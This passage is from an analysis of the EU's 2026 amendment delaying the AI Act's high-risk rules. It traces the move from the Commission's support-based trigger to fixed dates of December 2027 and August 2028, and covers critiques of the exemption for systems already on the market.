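The Commission did not carry out the impact assessment that campaigners had demanded in July. It argued that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". That is hard to accept, at least for the delay. Three weeks later, Denmark asked governments to choose between the Commission's trigger, a trigger with more national involvement, and dates that did not depend on support measures. It also asked whether they wanted a longer or shorter extension. The Commission could have compared the same options before it made its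 proposal.

### Governments' doubts about the trigger

By early December, even governments that wanted a pause objected to how the Commission planned to introduce it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act’s key duties* that they found the criteria unclear and the timing unpredictable, and wanted national authorities to be more involved. Others asked what would happen if the support tools were still missing under the new timetable, or if the amendment did not pass before August 2026.

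The Commission answered them on 15 December. On the criteria, it cited its two requests for standards, which it said covered everything companies needed support for. But it also planned to use guidelines where standards were badly delayed, and it did not say how many standards had to be ready before it could decide. On predictability, it cited the two final dates and added that 2 June 2027 was in practice the last day a decision could bring the Annex III rules forward.

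The Commission argued that its decision would only confirm that support was available and would not amend or supplement the Act, so it could decide alone, without a delegated act to which the Parliament could have objected. But the Commission understated the decision's power, because choosing when to confirm that support was adequate would have let it choose, within limits, when the rules began.

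The Commission said that if standards were late again, guidelines would take their place, and that companies could comply without standards in any case because these are voluntary. Consumer representatives had used the same point to argue against any delay. The Commission's position was still consistent, because it had argued for postponement on the grounds that compliance without support would be costlier, not impossible. But if guidelines could take the place of standards in December 2027, they might also have done so in August 2026 had they been ready. The memorandum lists twelve sets of guidance still in preparation, so guidance was running late as well as standards.

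Some of the companies the delay was meant to help disliked the trigger too. The KI Bundesverband, Germany's AI association, complained in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that companies "cannot plan around a Commission decision" whose timing the Commission controlled, and asked for fixed dates.

### From proposal to law

On 23 January 2026, soon after Cyprus took over the Council presidency, its first compromise text replaced the trigger mechanism with fixed dates "in the interest of legal certainty and predictability for the market", according to the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2026). The Commission's two final dates became the only dates. Denmark and Ireland supported the change in written comments, which are collected in the Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

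In March, two committees of MEPs also voted for fixed dates, by 101 to 9 with 8 abstentions, because important standards might not be ready by August, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The full Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the same two dates for the high-risk rules as the Council's draft. MEPs wanted existing systems to comply with the rules on marking AI-generated content three months earlier than the Commission had proposed.

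| Rules | Original date | Commission, November 2025 | Parliament, March 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after a decision, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after a decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
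| Marking by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

By the end of March, the Council's draft and the Parliament's position had the same start dates for the high-risk rules, but the delay could not be adopted until negotiators agreed on the rest of the text. They had to settle how the Act should apply to products that other safety laws already cover. They also added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which create sexual images of real people without their consent. In February, Finland had warned that adding new bans would push adoption closer to August and leave companies too little notice.

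The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May, according to Toolmint's *EU Reaches Provisional Agreement on the "Digital Omnibus"* (2026). The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, which was much weaker support than in March. The totals do not show which part of the deal reduced support. The Council approved it on 29 June, and the amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It is now the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

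The delay became law on 27 July, six days before the Annex III rules were due to start. Finland's warning was justified. The May deal gave companies good reason to expect more time, but until the delay became law, the maker of the CV-sorting software was still legally required to comply from 2 August.

The final text also gives governments until 2 August 2027 to open their regulatory sandboxes, a year later than before, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Because the text delays the Annex III rules longer than the sandboxes, start-ups should have at least four months to test their systems with a regulator before they must comply.

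With the trigger gone, the start dates are fixed, as they were in the original Act, whether or not the standards are ready. In the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, the Parliament and the Council say that the Commission should have support measures in place "in due time". But the high-risk rules will start on the new dates even if it does not, so the same dispute could arise in 2027 if the standards are late again.

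### Too weak or too burdensome

Critics of the delay say some high-risk systems may never have to follow the rules. The Act still exempts systems already on the market, and the amendment postponed the cut-off date for that exemption along with the rules. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, gave Soares the example of a hiring system launched before 2 December 2027, which could stay outside the law "indefinitely". Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP, called the exemption "a loophole" and said the timetable encouraged companies to launch their riskiest systems early, because those carry the most obligations.

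Under the exemption, a company that lawfully sold even one unit before the cut-off can keep selling new units of the same type and model afterwards, according to the recitals of the adopted text from the Council of the EU. The separate 2030 deadline for public authorities' systems does not cover a private employer's hiring software.

How many products stay exempt will depend on how often companies redesign them. A developer that wants to keep the exemption has to avoid significant design changes, which is a serious drawback in a field that moves this quickly. Vranken's prediction that "a large part" of the high-risk systems launched before December 2027 will never have to comply is therefore uncertain. Still, companies have an incentive to launch early, and fixed dates probably strengthen it. Companies now know the exact cut-off date, which under the trigger they could not have been sure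 of more than six months ahead.

Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) makes the opposite complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", so Brussels has only gained time. This description of the changes is largely right for Annex III systems. The Commission wrote in November that its amendments did not affect the substantive requirements. The maker of the CV-sorting software has sixteen more months to prepare, but will then face much the same rules on data, documentation and human oversight.

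The adopted law takes machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028. It also narrows the definition of a "safety component", so an AI feature that only assists the user or improves performance will not automatically make a product high-risk, provided that a failure would not endanger health or safety. Some manufacturers will therefore avoid the high-risk duties altogether, which goes beyond the literal meaning of the calls to stop the clock.
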